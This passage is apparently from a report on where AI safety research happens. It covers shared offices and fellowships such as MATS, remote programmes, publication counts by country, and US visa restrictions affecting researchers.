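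This is a somewhat unfair test of the index, because prizes also go to important work that builds on earlier discoveries. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that prizes are only a makeshift standard. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a small difference in *D* as a difference in breakthroughs.

A paper with an original idea may still get a low *D* score. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) analysed 41 million papers and found that those drawing on more novel sources tended to be less disruptive. In the 2023 study, remote teams mixed disciplines more often than on-site teams (36% compared with 29%), so they may be combining ideas in new ways without displacing older work. However, Lin and colleagues found that papers by remote teams were less likely to introduce a new scientific concept (0.32% compared with 0.40%). That comparison doesn't depend on *D*, but it doesn't control for other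 factors.

### The evidence from computer science

Very little of this research covers papers like those in AI safety. Lin and colleagues left out 4.8 million conference papers because citation practices might differ between conferences and journals, but much of the best-known work in machine learning appears at conferences. Only about 3% of the papers in Chen and colleagues' sample were in computer science. In mathematics, computer science and engineering combined, teams that split up lost 1.1 points, nearly twice the average for all fields. That estimate covers all six decades, so it doesn't show whether the loss continued after 2010.

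The index is unevenly reliable in computer science. Huang and Xie tested it on papers linked to the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, and on winners of Test of Time awards, which recognise influential older papers. It ranked the Turing papers above ordinary papers 79% of the time, but the Test of Time papers only 55% of the time. Zhou and colleagues used another database and got 63% for Turing papers. Both Turing samples contained fewer than 40 papers.

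None of the 2026 papers on the index repeats the comparison between remote and on-site teams, so we don't know whether the small disadvantage would still appear with a better measure. The contribution statements don't depend on the index, and they are of more practical use to a laboratory. A laboratory that hires a junior researcher abroad should make sure that person helps choose the question as well as run the experiments.

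## Shared offices, residential fellowships and remote programmes in AI safety (2018–2026)

Some people in AI safety rented offices where independent researchers and small organisations could work side by side. Others paid newcomers to spend a few months in Berkeley or London, or ran research projects entirely online. Hundreds of people have now been through these offices and programmes, so it should be possible to tell from their records whether newcomers do better in a hub.

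### The Lightcone offices

In August 2021 Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured made it their main base, and many independent researchers worked there too. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used it in total, including guests and people who came only for a party.

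Rent was about $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. Lightcone's staff time added roughly $75,000 a year, for a total of about $1.4 million a year. In a separate set of accounts, Lightcone gives $2.25 million for one year, but that includes other properties it leased, known as the Lighthouses.

Lightcone closed the office in March 2023, more because Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, had lost faith in the movement it served than because of the cost. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, had collapsed the previous November. Habryka also thought that people worried about AI had helped to create the leading AI companies and speed up the race between them. If he was right, an office that made everyone in the movement more effective could do harm. His objection was to the work itself, so it would apply equally to a very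 good remote programme.

His colleague Ben Pace thought that few new projects had come out of the office, except between people who already had a long history together. The Lightcone offices may have closed too soon for new collaborations to form. They were open for only about nineteen months, while the Paris laboratories that moved into a shared building took two years or more to start writing papers together.

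Many alignment researchers had also told Habryka that they thought more clearly once they left Berkeley or kept away from the core of its community, though he did not know whether their work had improved. He attributed their experience to the Bay Area's status hierarchy, in which the stakes were high and the rules unclear, so people felt they had to hold certain views to be taken seriously. He admitted that he had himself given in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the office.

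A participant in the MATS fellowship had the opposite experience. Replying to Lightcone's announcement, they estimated that talking to the researchers at the office had made them learn alignment more than three times as fast as when nobody around them worked on it. Neither report involves any measurement, but the two are compatible, because a beginner needs people to ask, while someone with unusual ideas may need some protection from other people's.

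Lightcone in effect replaced permanent co-location with temporary gatherings. It spent $7 million to $8 million renovating a Berkeley hotel, now called Lighthaven, which mostly hosts conferences, workshops and retreats. Lightcone put Lighthaven's operating losses at about $1.5 million in its first years. When the office closed, Pace wrote that he would prefer something like a continuous festival to a room full of people whom Lightcone was committed to supporting for years.

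### The offices that followed

FAR.AI opened its own space, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley the same month the Lightcone offices closed. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* reported about 30 members after half a year, most of them from four organisations, and a target of 40 to 50. Members' dues cover all or nearly all of the daily running costs. According to FAR.AI's page *Programs*, visitors can now stay free for up to four weeks.

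Constellation, also in Berkeley, depends much more on grants. It began as a project of Redwood Research. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for its office, which people from roughly 20 organisations were using, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Two more grants followed a year later, totalling $16.75 million according to Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses*. They paid for research, workshops and fellowships as well as the office.

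The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued for a second centre in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*. London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and government officials were within half an hour. It also had many engineers and researchers who wanted to work on AI safety but would not or could not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. LISA soon housed Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, along with several other small organisations and training programmes.

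San Francisco got a comparable space later, although Berkeley is across the bay. *Thoughts on running an office & community space in San Francisco*, a set of planning notes, explains that the AI companies and start-ups are in the city and that people there don't want to cross the bridge. Mox now offers coworking and event space in San Francisco, and invites safety researchers visiting from Washington, London and other hubs. So the Bay Area, which outsiders treat as one hub, has needed at least two sets of offices.

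| Office | City | People | Published money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone offices | Berkeley | 500–600 over nineteen months, with guests | About $1.4 million a year |
| Constellation | Berkeley | Over 300 visitors a week | Grants of $3 million and $16.75 million, the second mostly for programmes |
| FAR Labs | Berkeley | About 30 members in 2023 | Dues roughly cover daily costs |
| LISA | London | Several organisations and training programmes | Grants of £563,600 and £1,268,000 |
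| Mox | San Francisco | No comparable count | Private offices from $3,200 a month for four people |

The figures for the two LISA grants come from Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support* and *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*, and the Mox price comes from Mox. Nobody can work out a cost per researcher from these figures, because one office counts members, another counts weekly visitors and a third counts everyone who has ever visited. None of the five has published a comparison of what its users produced there with what similar people produced elsewhere.

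### MATS and its terms

MATS, one of the largest programmes that bring newcomers to the hubs, is offering its winter 2027 fellows twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, with $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel. It has 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

MATS has grown quickly. Its *Summer 2025* cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. A year later, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In autumn 2026, MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

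MATS made offers to about 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026, or about one in eighteen. Applicants for the current round took a reasoning test, and those who got further in the experimental track also took a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then set their own interviews and tests and ranked the people they wanted. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that roughly half of its fellows come from outside the United States.

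MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and computing it values at $24,000 over twelve weeks, although technical fellows may get up to twice as much computing. That is at least $43,200 per fellow before housing, food, flights, offices and staff. A remote fellow would need the same computing and something to live on, so most of that $43,200 would remain if the programme moved online.

According to MATS's *Winter 2026* page, fellows work 40 hours a week on a research project, though MATS sometimes lets a very strong candidate with other duties work 20. A mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week and answers messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles.

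Little of that supervision needs a shared office, since an hour a week with a mentor works over video. A remote fellow would miss the daily contact with other fellows and the wider safety community. MATS describes this contact as a core part of the programme and gives it as the reason for wanting fellows there in person.

MATS accepts some remote fellows case by case, depending mainly on the mentor. The winter 2027 announcement limits this option to "exceptional candidates". If MATS applies that rule, its remote fellows are probably stronger than the average fellow, so a simple comparison of remote and in-person fellows would make remote work look better than it is.

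### What the alumni reported

In 2024 MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. When asked what had been valuable, 82% said their peers were the best part of the programme or a significant part of it, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Of the respondents, 63% had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the connections MATS asked about.

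The people who replied may well be the ones who got the most out of it. The 72 replies were a 46% response rate, so there were about 157 alumni, and 45 of those who replied (63%) had met a collaborator. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the other 85 met one, to 83%, if all of them did. It is probably somewhere in the middle, but the survey results aren't enough to determine where.

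Just under half of those who replied had a job or internship in alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers don't get colleagues through an employer, which helps explain why so many wanted desks at places like LISA. One of them called the work "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met through MATS made all the difference. Another came away feeling they had no place in the community.

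Two thirds of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. Of those asked about a publication, 78% thought it possibly or probably would not have existed without MATS. These answers are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and "possibly" is a broad category. They also reflect the combined effect of money, mentorship, free time and peers, so even if the guesses are right, they don't show how much the physical location contributed.

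The survey reports no results by location, and could hardly have done so. In the 2023 programme, for example, MATS Research trained everyone remotely and then brought those who continued to Berkeley for the research, so there was no remote research group to compare them with.

### The comparison MATS could have made

The four-month extension that followed the winter 2023–24 programme came much closer to a test, because the main difference between participants was where they worked. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 applicants. About 45% of those accepted worked at LISA, 11% at FAR Labs and 45% remotely. All had finished the main programme, had a mentor's endorsement, worked full-time and were offered a research manager.

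Those who worked remotely mostly cited visa problems or personal reasons. Some were already in the United States but preferred to work elsewhere in the country rather than in Berkeley, and didn't explain further. Of the people who signed up for the LISA hub, 17% spent little or no time there.

Three quarters of the scholars published their results, counting blog posts and code. A follow-up five months after the extension covered only 18 people, of whom 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and three (17%) had no paid work.

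MATS knew where each person had worked but did not report these results by location, so the most useful comparison in AI safety is missing. Its other survey would not have provided it, because only 16 people answered and most of them had been at LISA. The retrospective does mention that remote scholars needed more help to meet others, and that some scholars worried about having no research community at home, for example in India.

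One cohort would have been too small to show much. With 16 people at LISA, 16 working remotely and three quarters of everyone publishing, the two groups' publication rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 150 in each group, a gap of 10 points would be enough. MATS may soon have that many, since about three quarters of recent fellows have gone on to its extension, which they can still do from Berkeley, London or anywhere else.

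Selection bias would remain a problem, because people with families or weak passports differ from those who can go to London on a month's notice. The best group to study would be fellows who all wanted to come and whose visas were approved or refused for reasons unrelated to their research. Comparing the results of those approved and those refused would be closer to a natural experiment than anything the field has now.

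MATS's job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes the organisation's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be", though MATS directs tens of millions of dollars to safety research each year. The new analyst is supposed to estimate what an extra fellow or mentor adds, which is harder than counting how many alumni have jobs. The advertisement lists the post as Berkeley, London or remote, but says the analyst should expect to spend most of their time in Berkeley.

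Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* provides even less evidence, because it is entirely in person and has no remote group for comparison. According to its web page, the fellowship offers five months in Berkeley with $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month in computing for experimental work, and over 80% of the first cohort now have full-time safety roles. Some fellows started work there on *AI 2027*, a scenario that became one of the most widely read pieces of writing on AI risk.

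### Programmes that run online

AI Safety Camp has run both in person and online. Its first camp, in April 2018, took five teams of up to four people to Gran Canaria for ten days, after some weeks of preparation online. Camps in Prague and near Madrid followed. The organisers planned the next one for Toronto in 2020 but moved it online when the pandemic began, and they have mostly run camps online since. Teams now spend three or four months on a project, usually at about ten hours a week. Experienced people propose the projects and choose their own teams.

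Too much changed at once for a fair comparison of the camp before and after 2020. It went from ten intense days to a few months of evenings and weekends, and from about 20 participants to more than a hundred. The field also grew, so someone who finished a camp in 2023 had many more jobs to apply for than someone who finished in 2018.

AI Safety Camp's organisers hired Arb Research, a consultancy, to evaluate the programme by surveying former participants and tracing their careers. In January 2024 Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants had become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each, or roughly $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. The study is not fully independent, because the organisers paid for it, and deciding who would have joined anyway takes a good deal of judgement, but the number of researchers the camp added to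 the field is the right thing to estimate.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, grew out of student groups and is now much bigger than the camp. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Each project's mentor picks a few people to work with remotely for about three months, and many participants also study or have a job. Some of the resulting papers have appeared at leading machine learning conferences. SPAR reaches people who can't give up three months' income, but it gives them less, including less time with their mentor.

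Apart Research runs weekend research hackathons that almost anyone can join, from home or at a local site. It invites the teams with the most promising results to develop them over several months with remote support. MATS selects people by their applications and test results, whereas Apart selects teams by work they have already produced. This matters for people without contacts, because safety employers rely heavily on having seen a candidate work. However, weekend hackathons mostly reward speed, and many research questions need slower, more patient work.

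EleutherAI began in 2020 as a chat server where strangers volunteered to try to reproduce OpenAI's language models. Without an office, they built a large public training dataset and a series of open-weight models, including the Pythia family, which researchers outside the companies still use to study how language models learn. Donated computing made this possible, and much of the work could be done remotely because people could divide up the code and check each other's results. Two of EleutherAI's founders later helped start Conjecture, a safety company, which they based in London.

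In August 2025 the group also ran its first summer research programme for newcomers. EleutherAI called it quite successful, although the organisers had little notice and no budget. The idea came from a conversation about how many people were joining the server eager to help but without research experience. Admitting them all to a chat server costs almost nothing, but that doesn't give each of them the experienced researcher they most lack.

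### Why nobody can rank them

| Programme | Place | Time | Who gets in | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London, some remote | 40 hours a week for 10–12 weeks | About 1 in 18 applicants in summer 2026 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | Berkeley | Five months | Selected applicants | Over 80% of first cohort in full-time safety roles |
| AI Safety Camp | Online | About 10 hours a week for 3–4 months | Project leads choose | 5–10% became researchers who otherwise would not have |
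| SPAR | Online | Mostly part-time, about 3 months | Mentors choose | Conference papers |
| Apart Research | Online and local sites | A weekend, then part-time | Nearly anyone, then the best teams | Papers from the best projects |
| EleutherAI | Online | Whatever volunteers can give | Nearly anyone | Datasets, models and papers |

MATS and AI Safety Camp measure their results differently. The MATS figure includes everyone who now works in the field, while the camp's includes only those who would not be there without it. Comparing the two directly makes MATS look about ten times as effective. Suppose, however, that 60 of every 100 MATS fellows would have found safety jobs anyway, which is quite possible since the programme rejects 17 of every 18 applicants. MATS would then have added 15 researchers per 100 fellows, rather than 75. At $43,200 each, 100 fellows cost at least $4.3 million, or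 about $288,000 per researcher added, which makes the camp look ten times cheaper.

This second calculation is no fairer than the first. The figure of 60 is invented, and mentoring may make people who would have joined anyway much better researchers. A MATS fellow also works about 480 hours, compared with perhaps 140 for a camp participant, so MATS pays for much more research as well as more training. If three months in Berkeley turn a passable researcher into one who can lead a team, counting heads will leave out most of the benefit.

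The programmes also share participants. Someone can spend a weekend with Apart, then a spring on a SPAR project, and get into MATS with the paper from that project. When that person is hired, all three programmes can claim a success. The cheap remote programmes may owe some of their results to residential programmes that train the same people later, and MATS may get some of its strong applicants through the remote programmes.

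The records support the conclusion that remote programmes can find and start off many more people for the same money, and that they can produce published research. Nobody has shown whether they train a given person as well as MATS does.

### Whether to move to the Bay Area

The opportunities available in 2026 give newcomers good reason to move. The best-funded fellowships are in Berkeley and London, and Constellation alone has more than 300 visitors a week, several of whom might be future employers. Someone without a track record will find it easier to earn a recommendation by working near people than by emailing them. Evidence from other fields also suggests that beginners benefit from moving, provided that they have a good supervisor in the new place.

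The free visits and short fellowships weaken the case for moving permanently. Someone can spend three months in Berkeley, meet the two or three people whose work is closest to theirs, and go home. Nearly half of the 2024 extension scholars did roughly that. If finding collaborators is harder than keeping them, as Catalini's research on laboratories suggests, the first few months should provide a large share of the benefit.

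Another argument concerns time. Some people in the field expect AI to take over much of its own research within a few years, and they see this as a reason to get to the centre of things at once. But moving also uses up time. If a move costs *m* months of work and then raises a person's output by a share *g*, it pays off only when the work that matters will go on for at least *T* months, where

*T* = *m*(1 + 1/*g*)

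Suppose that finding a flat, dealing with paperwork and settling in take a month and a half of working time. Counting from the start of the move, a researcher whose output rises by 10% would need sixteen and a half months to make up the lost time, and one whose output rises by 5% would need more than two and a half years. A beginner who really does learn three times as fast after moving would make it up in about ten weeks. Short AI timelines are therefore a good reason for some beginners to move quickly, but if anything a reason for an established researcher with working collaborations to stay put.

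Relocating is hardest for mid-career people. A 24-year-old can live in fellowship housing for twelve weeks, but a 40-year-old engineer may have a mortgage, a partner with a job and children in school. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have come without a stipend, which suggests that the early programmes drew many people who could afford to take risks. The field loses a good deal by making it hard for older people to join, because it is short of managers and supervisors, and an experienced engineer could probably fill those roles sooner than a new graduate.

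### More hubs or bigger ones

Opening offices elsewhere is one way to help people who can't move to California, and the examples suggest that an office doesn't have to be large. FAR Labs was nearly covering its costs with about 30 members. Since most of the measured benefits of proximity come from sharing a building, 30 people sharing an office in another city may help each other about as much as 30 people in Berkeley, at least once they have a few experienced researchers.

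Rent matters here, because the same money can support people directly. Take an office that costs *C* a month and raises the output of *n* regular users by a share *g*. It adds *ng* researcher-months of work each month. If supporting one more researcher somewhere cheaper costs *s* a month, the office is the better use of the money only when

*g* > *C*/(*ns*)

The Lightcone offices cost about $116,000 a month. With 100 regular users, they would have had to make everyone 29% more productive to match spending the same money on researchers elsewhere at $4,000 a month each. At $8,000 a month, which is closer to what a fellowship pays once computing is included, the required gain falls to about 15%. Both figures hold only if the extra researchers exist and somebody can supervise them. If supervisors are scarce, funding more junior researchers produces less than calculated here, and helping existing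 researchers looks better.

The shortage of supervisors is also the best argument against opening many hubs. Six experienced people in one building can look after a cohort and fill in for each other, but if they are split across six cities, each group may depend on a single person. Multiple sites also divide the organisers' time. Pace estimated that he had to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space to know how it was working, and found two sites a burden to run even in one city.

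Supporters of more hubs hope that distance will protect the field from groupthink, and Habryka's account of Berkeley gives them some reason to. When researchers share an office with their friends, their likely employers and some of the staff of their largest funder, disagreeing can hurt their friendships and careers. Fox and colleagues promised that LISA would guard against groupthink by supporting many research agendas, since nobody knows which will matter.

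Opening a hub in a second city does not guarantee independent judgement, though. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who lead MATS, were on the team that founded LISA. LISA planned to ask MATS mentors for references when choosing residents, and it shared a funder with Constellation. People in London may well debate different things, but a proposal that this network dislikes could fail in both places. A new hub would add more independence if it had its own funders and drew its senior people from elsewhere, such as a local university, but it would probably also be harder to start.

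## Where published AI safety research comes from (2019–2026)

A new hub could recruit senior people from outside the existing network only if enough researchers there already work on safety. Authors all over the world have written tens of thousands of safety articles, if safety includes everything that makes AI more reliable. But most full-time staff of dedicated safety organisations work near San Francisco or London.

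### A broad count of articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts English-language safety articles by the countries where their authors work. Of those published between 2019 and 2024, 21% had an author at an American organisation, 12% at a Chinese one and 4% at an Indian one. Its figures imply a total of about 56,000 articles.

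| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as share of country's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19.4% |
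| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 100 | 9.6% |

The cities that dominate AI safety hiring hardly stand out in this count. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published the most articles, followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Stanford and Berkeley are in the top ten, but together they published at most about 1.5% of the articles. No British organisation is in the top ten.

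One reason is the Emerging Technology Observatory's definition of AI safety research, which includes explaining models' decisions, reducing bias, coping with faulty data and testing systems before use, as well as alignment. The Observatory leaves out research agendas and is less likely to count articles that mainly reframe a problem, so it probably misses some of the conceptual work done in Berkeley.

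Software decided which articles fit the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its article database reports that, in a test, 73% of the articles the software labelled as safety research were correctly labelled, and that the software found 80% of the actual safety articles. If it does equally well on the whole database, the true total is about 91% of the count (0.73/0.80). But errors may be more common for some countries than others.

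The American share is probably too low, because the total includes articles with no recorded country. If a quarter of articles had no recorded country, the United States would have 28% of the rest. China's share is also uncertain, because the count leaves out articles without an English title or abstract.

The decline in the American figures also doesn't show that American safety research is shrinking. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* put the American share at 40% for 2017–2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30% for 2018–2023, or about 13,500 articles. The latest count is only 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output was growing. The fall must therefore come at least partly from changes in the data. The Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that it had corrected many authors' affiliations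 and removed one of its sources, which lowered some countries' counts.

### Why few Indian articles are highly cited

An Indian safety article is less than a third as likely as an American one to be highly cited. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the country tables defines highly cited articles as the most-cited 10% from each year, so articles are compared only with others of the same age, and the gap can't be explained by India's articles being newer. Their newness does affect the average number of citations, which is 13 for Indian articles and 48 for American ones, because India's yearly output grew almost sixteenfold in five years and new articles have had little time to collect citations.

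Emigration better explains India's low share. The count goes by where authors work, so an Indian researcher at Stanford adds to the American figures. In 2022, most leading AI researchers who had studied in India worked abroad, according to MacroPolo. If the people most likely to write a highly cited article tend to leave, India's share will be low even if moving doesn't improve their chances of writing one.

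International collaboration probably matters too, because an article counts once for every country with an author on it. Suppose two countries do equally good research, and in each, 5% of purely domestic articles and 25% of international ones are highly cited. If 10% of the first country's articles are international, its share of highly cited articles is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If 60% of the second country's articles are international, its share is 17%. These figures are invented, but the gap is about as large as the real one between India and the United States. A similar effect may explain why Australia does so well.

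Other likely causes are shortages of money and equipment in poorer countries, and readers paying less attention to universities they don't know. The software may also label marginal articles as safety research more often in India than elsewhere. The data can't separate these explanations, so the 4% figure is a poor measure of how good Indian researchers are. If Indian articles were highly cited as often as American ones, India would have about 320 highly cited articles instead of 100.

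### Safety papers at three conferences

A narrower count covers ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified all 55,794 papers they accepted between 2019 and 2026, except those for NeurIPS 2026, using their titles and abstracts. It put fairness and general reliability in their own categories, which left 2,328 papers (4.2%) on AI safety. Only 585 of these were from 2019 to 2024, compared with about 56,000 in the broad count.

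The number of accepted AI safety papers rose 111-fold, from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026. The conferences grew about 4.4-fold over that period, and safety's share of accepted papers rose 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%.

Most of the growth came from people with no visible tie to the dedicated safety organisations. The dataset's compilers searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of known safety organisations, programmes and funders. They found a link in about 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could get, down from about a third over the previous seven years. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links to organisations. Including those would raise the 2026 share by less than two percentage points.

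That leaves about 800 safety papers in one year from researchers who seem to have managed without the field's fellowships, offices or grants. This is much better evidence that safety research can grow outside the network than that it can grow outside the hubs, because a doctoral student at Stanford with ordinary university funding would count as having no link to the network despite living in the Bay Area. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, is on the list of safety organisations and led 46 of the papers, almost as many as MATS with 48, although the method was somewhat generous to Mila. The dataset is public, so somebody could add the authors' cities and find out how many work far from a hub.

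The conference papers are also an unrepresentative sample of what safety researchers do. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, accounts for 657 of the papers, and alignment training for 457. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming, which both involve trying to make models fail, together account for nearly 600. Only 34 papers are on scheming and deception, and nine are on control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm.

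People at dedicated organisations do work on these neglected subjects, but they publish much of their work as preprints, company reports or, in the case of many MATS alumni, forum posts. Counting only conference papers therefore exaggerates the share of research done outside the network. If people inside it sent only a third of their work to these conferences and everyone else sent all of theirs, the network's true share in 2026 would be 450 of 1,254 papers, or 36% instead of 16%. The one-third is a guess, but the correction could easily be that large.

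Those inside the network depend heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy. Authors credited it in 120 papers and the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten. A researcher whose ideas don't appeal to Open Philanthropy may find it easier to work on safety from an ordinary university post than from an office in Berkeley.

### Where the full-time jobs are

In addition to about 620 technical staff, the 2025 estimate includes nearly 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. The same method gave a total of about 400 three years earlier.

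The estimate doesn't list organisations' cities, but most have a well-known main office, so their technical staff can be roughly tallied by location. If closed organisations and one duplicate entry are excluded, about 270 people (44%) belong to organisations based in the Bay Area and another 120 (20%) to organisations based in London. Some of them work elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, has staff in both places. Among the remaining organisations, the largest is Apart Research, which has 40 technical staff and runs its programmes mostly online.

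Britain has a much larger share of these jobs than of the broad safety literature, while China and India have much smaller ones:

| Country | Share of safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of technical staff at listed organisations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | More than half |
| United Kingdom | 4% | Over a fifth |
| China | 12% | Under 2% |
| India | 4% | None found |

Part of this gap comes from how the list was made. Its compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations known for AI safety, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. One reader objected that this counts people who work at safety organisations and leaves out many who work on safety in university departments. The same reader suggested looking harder at Chinese institutes.

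China is clearly undercounted. The list includes one Chinese technical group, a team of ten at Peking University. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified 11 key groups in the country and found nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the Beijing organisation Concordia AI counted about 36 such papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. If the definitions match, Chinese output has almost quadrupled in two years. The article adds that the research groups are concentrated in universities, where a search for safety organisations would tend to miss them.

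The list may also undercount the Bay Area. It gives OpenAI 15 technical safety staff and ten others. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) counted about 373 people working on safety at four AI companies, about 200 of them at OpenAI. Using 200 instead of 15 for OpenAI's technical staff would raise the Bay Area's share from 44% to about 57%. The two counts may use different definitions, but a gap this large shows how little outsiders know about the companies' staffing.

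These numbers would be hard to get right even with a careful census. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS Research, mentions one person who held senior positions at four organisations and could be counted four times. The contractor was not counted at all. Organisations that spend only part of their time on AI are just as hard to count. The concentration in two cities is too strong for such errors to overturn, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

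### The same pattern in research on AI bias

Research on bias in AI has its own conferences and does not depend on the safety organisations in Berkeley and London, but it is also geographically concentrated. In *Whose fairness?* (2026), Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues examined 692 papers and found that 48.7% had first authors in the United States. China had 51 papers by first author, Britain 47 and India 20.

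They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country produces the same number of papers and close to 1 if one country produces them all. It came to 0.78 across the 52 countries with at least one paper. Countries without any don't affect that figure. If *m* of *n* countries contribute and the coefficient among them is *G*, the coefficient for all *n* is

1 − (*m*/*n*)(1 − *G*)

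With 195 countries in the world, this gives 0.94.

American authors were most dominant in general work on fairness, where they were first authors of 58.3% of papers. This work produces the definitions and tests that others use to study hospitals or chatbots. Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work in Nepal, had earlier found that language models showed biases there that tests developed elsewhere did not fully capture. They acknowledge that their new data don't show whether this concentration of authorship makes methods work less well in other countries. But someone who knows a society is more likely to notice what a test leaves out, and the same could be true of safety tests in languages that few people in San Francisco speak.

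The American share is more than twice as large here as in the broad safety count, even though the broad count includes research on bias. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases, then followed citations to find more papers. This favours well-known papers, and the American share of safety articles rises from 21% to 30% among highly cited ones. They think broader coverage could shrink the imbalance but probably wouldn't reverse it.

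India again had few citations per paper and, despite its large technical workforce, few collaborations. The most common partnership was between the United States and Britain, with 29 joint papers. India's results support the idea that a lack of connections explains some of its low citation rate in safety, but they are based on only 25 papers.

### Researchers the network has missed

Because of selection effects, these counts can't show whether a researcher would do better work after moving to a hub. They are more useful for identifying people outside the dedicated organisations, many of whom already have jobs, students and published safety papers.

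This matters because the field is short of supervisors. If, as a guess, each senior researcher supervised four of the roughly 800 unlinked conference papers in 2026, there would be about 200 of these researchers, twice the number of mentors in a recent MATS cohort. Many will be busy with their own students, and some may care about making chatbots reliable but not about the catastrophic risks that led others to found safety organisations. But their names are on the papers, so a remote programme that needs mentors could write to them.

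## Visas, access to models and centres outside the United States and Britain (2019–2026)

A remote programme could recruit supervisors and students in dozens of countries, but it couldn't bring all of them to Berkeley. How hard it is to get there depends mostly on a person's passport, and in 2026 it also changed from month to month because American courts kept striking down new visa rules.

### American rules in December 2026

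A Nigerian fellow has far worse prospects of getting a U.S. visa than a fellow from India or Brazil. On 1 January 2026 the United States stopped issuing Nigerians visitor visas, student and exchange visas (the F, M and J classes) and immigrant visas, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Suspension of Visa Issuance to Foreign Nationals* (2026). A fellow would normally need one of these for a three-month fellowship. Dual nationals can apply with another passport, and officials can make an exception for someone whose travel serves the national interest. The suspension does not apply to people who were already in the country, or held a valid visa, on the day it began.

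It also doesn't cover temporary work visas, so an American laboratory can in principle still employ a Nigerian for three years, even though a fellowship can't host the same person for twelve weeks.

Nationals of 12 other African countries, including Sudan and Mali, can get almost no American visa of any kind. Vanguard's *Full List* (2026) still listed 26 African countries under full or partial suspension on 30 November. Kenya, South Africa, Ghana and Ethiopia are not among them, and neither India nor Brazil is on the worldwide list.

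Two other measures concern immigrant visas, which are for people who want to settle. In August a court in Manhattan threw out a separate suspension covering 75 countries, as Vanguard's *US judge strikes down Trump visa ban affecting Nigeria, 74 other countries* (2026) reports. Brazil was one of the 75. The ruling did little for Nigerians, since the January suspension covers the same visas. Days later the government paused immigrant visa appointments worldwide, saying that consular officers needed training in new screening rules. Ukoh's *What Does Trump's Visa Pause Mean for the Nigerian Creative?* (2026) describes the reaction in Nigeria. Neither measure stops an Indian or Brazilian from coming for a few months.

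Such a visitor would often use a J-1 exchange visa, which requires a government-approved sponsor. A small safety organisation usually has to find a university or agency to act as sponsor. Some exchange visitors must afterwards spend two years in their home country, as the Fulbright scientists did. In December 2024 the State Department removed India and Brazil from the list of countries whose visitors must return because of their skills, but anyone with government funding must still return.

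Oduah (2026), in *US judge tosses new visa rules for Nigerians, other foreign students, journalists*, reports that in November a federal judge struck down a plan to admit foreign students for at most four years at a time. Many doctorates take longer, so many doctoral students would have had to apply for an extension partway through their research.

### The $100,000 fee

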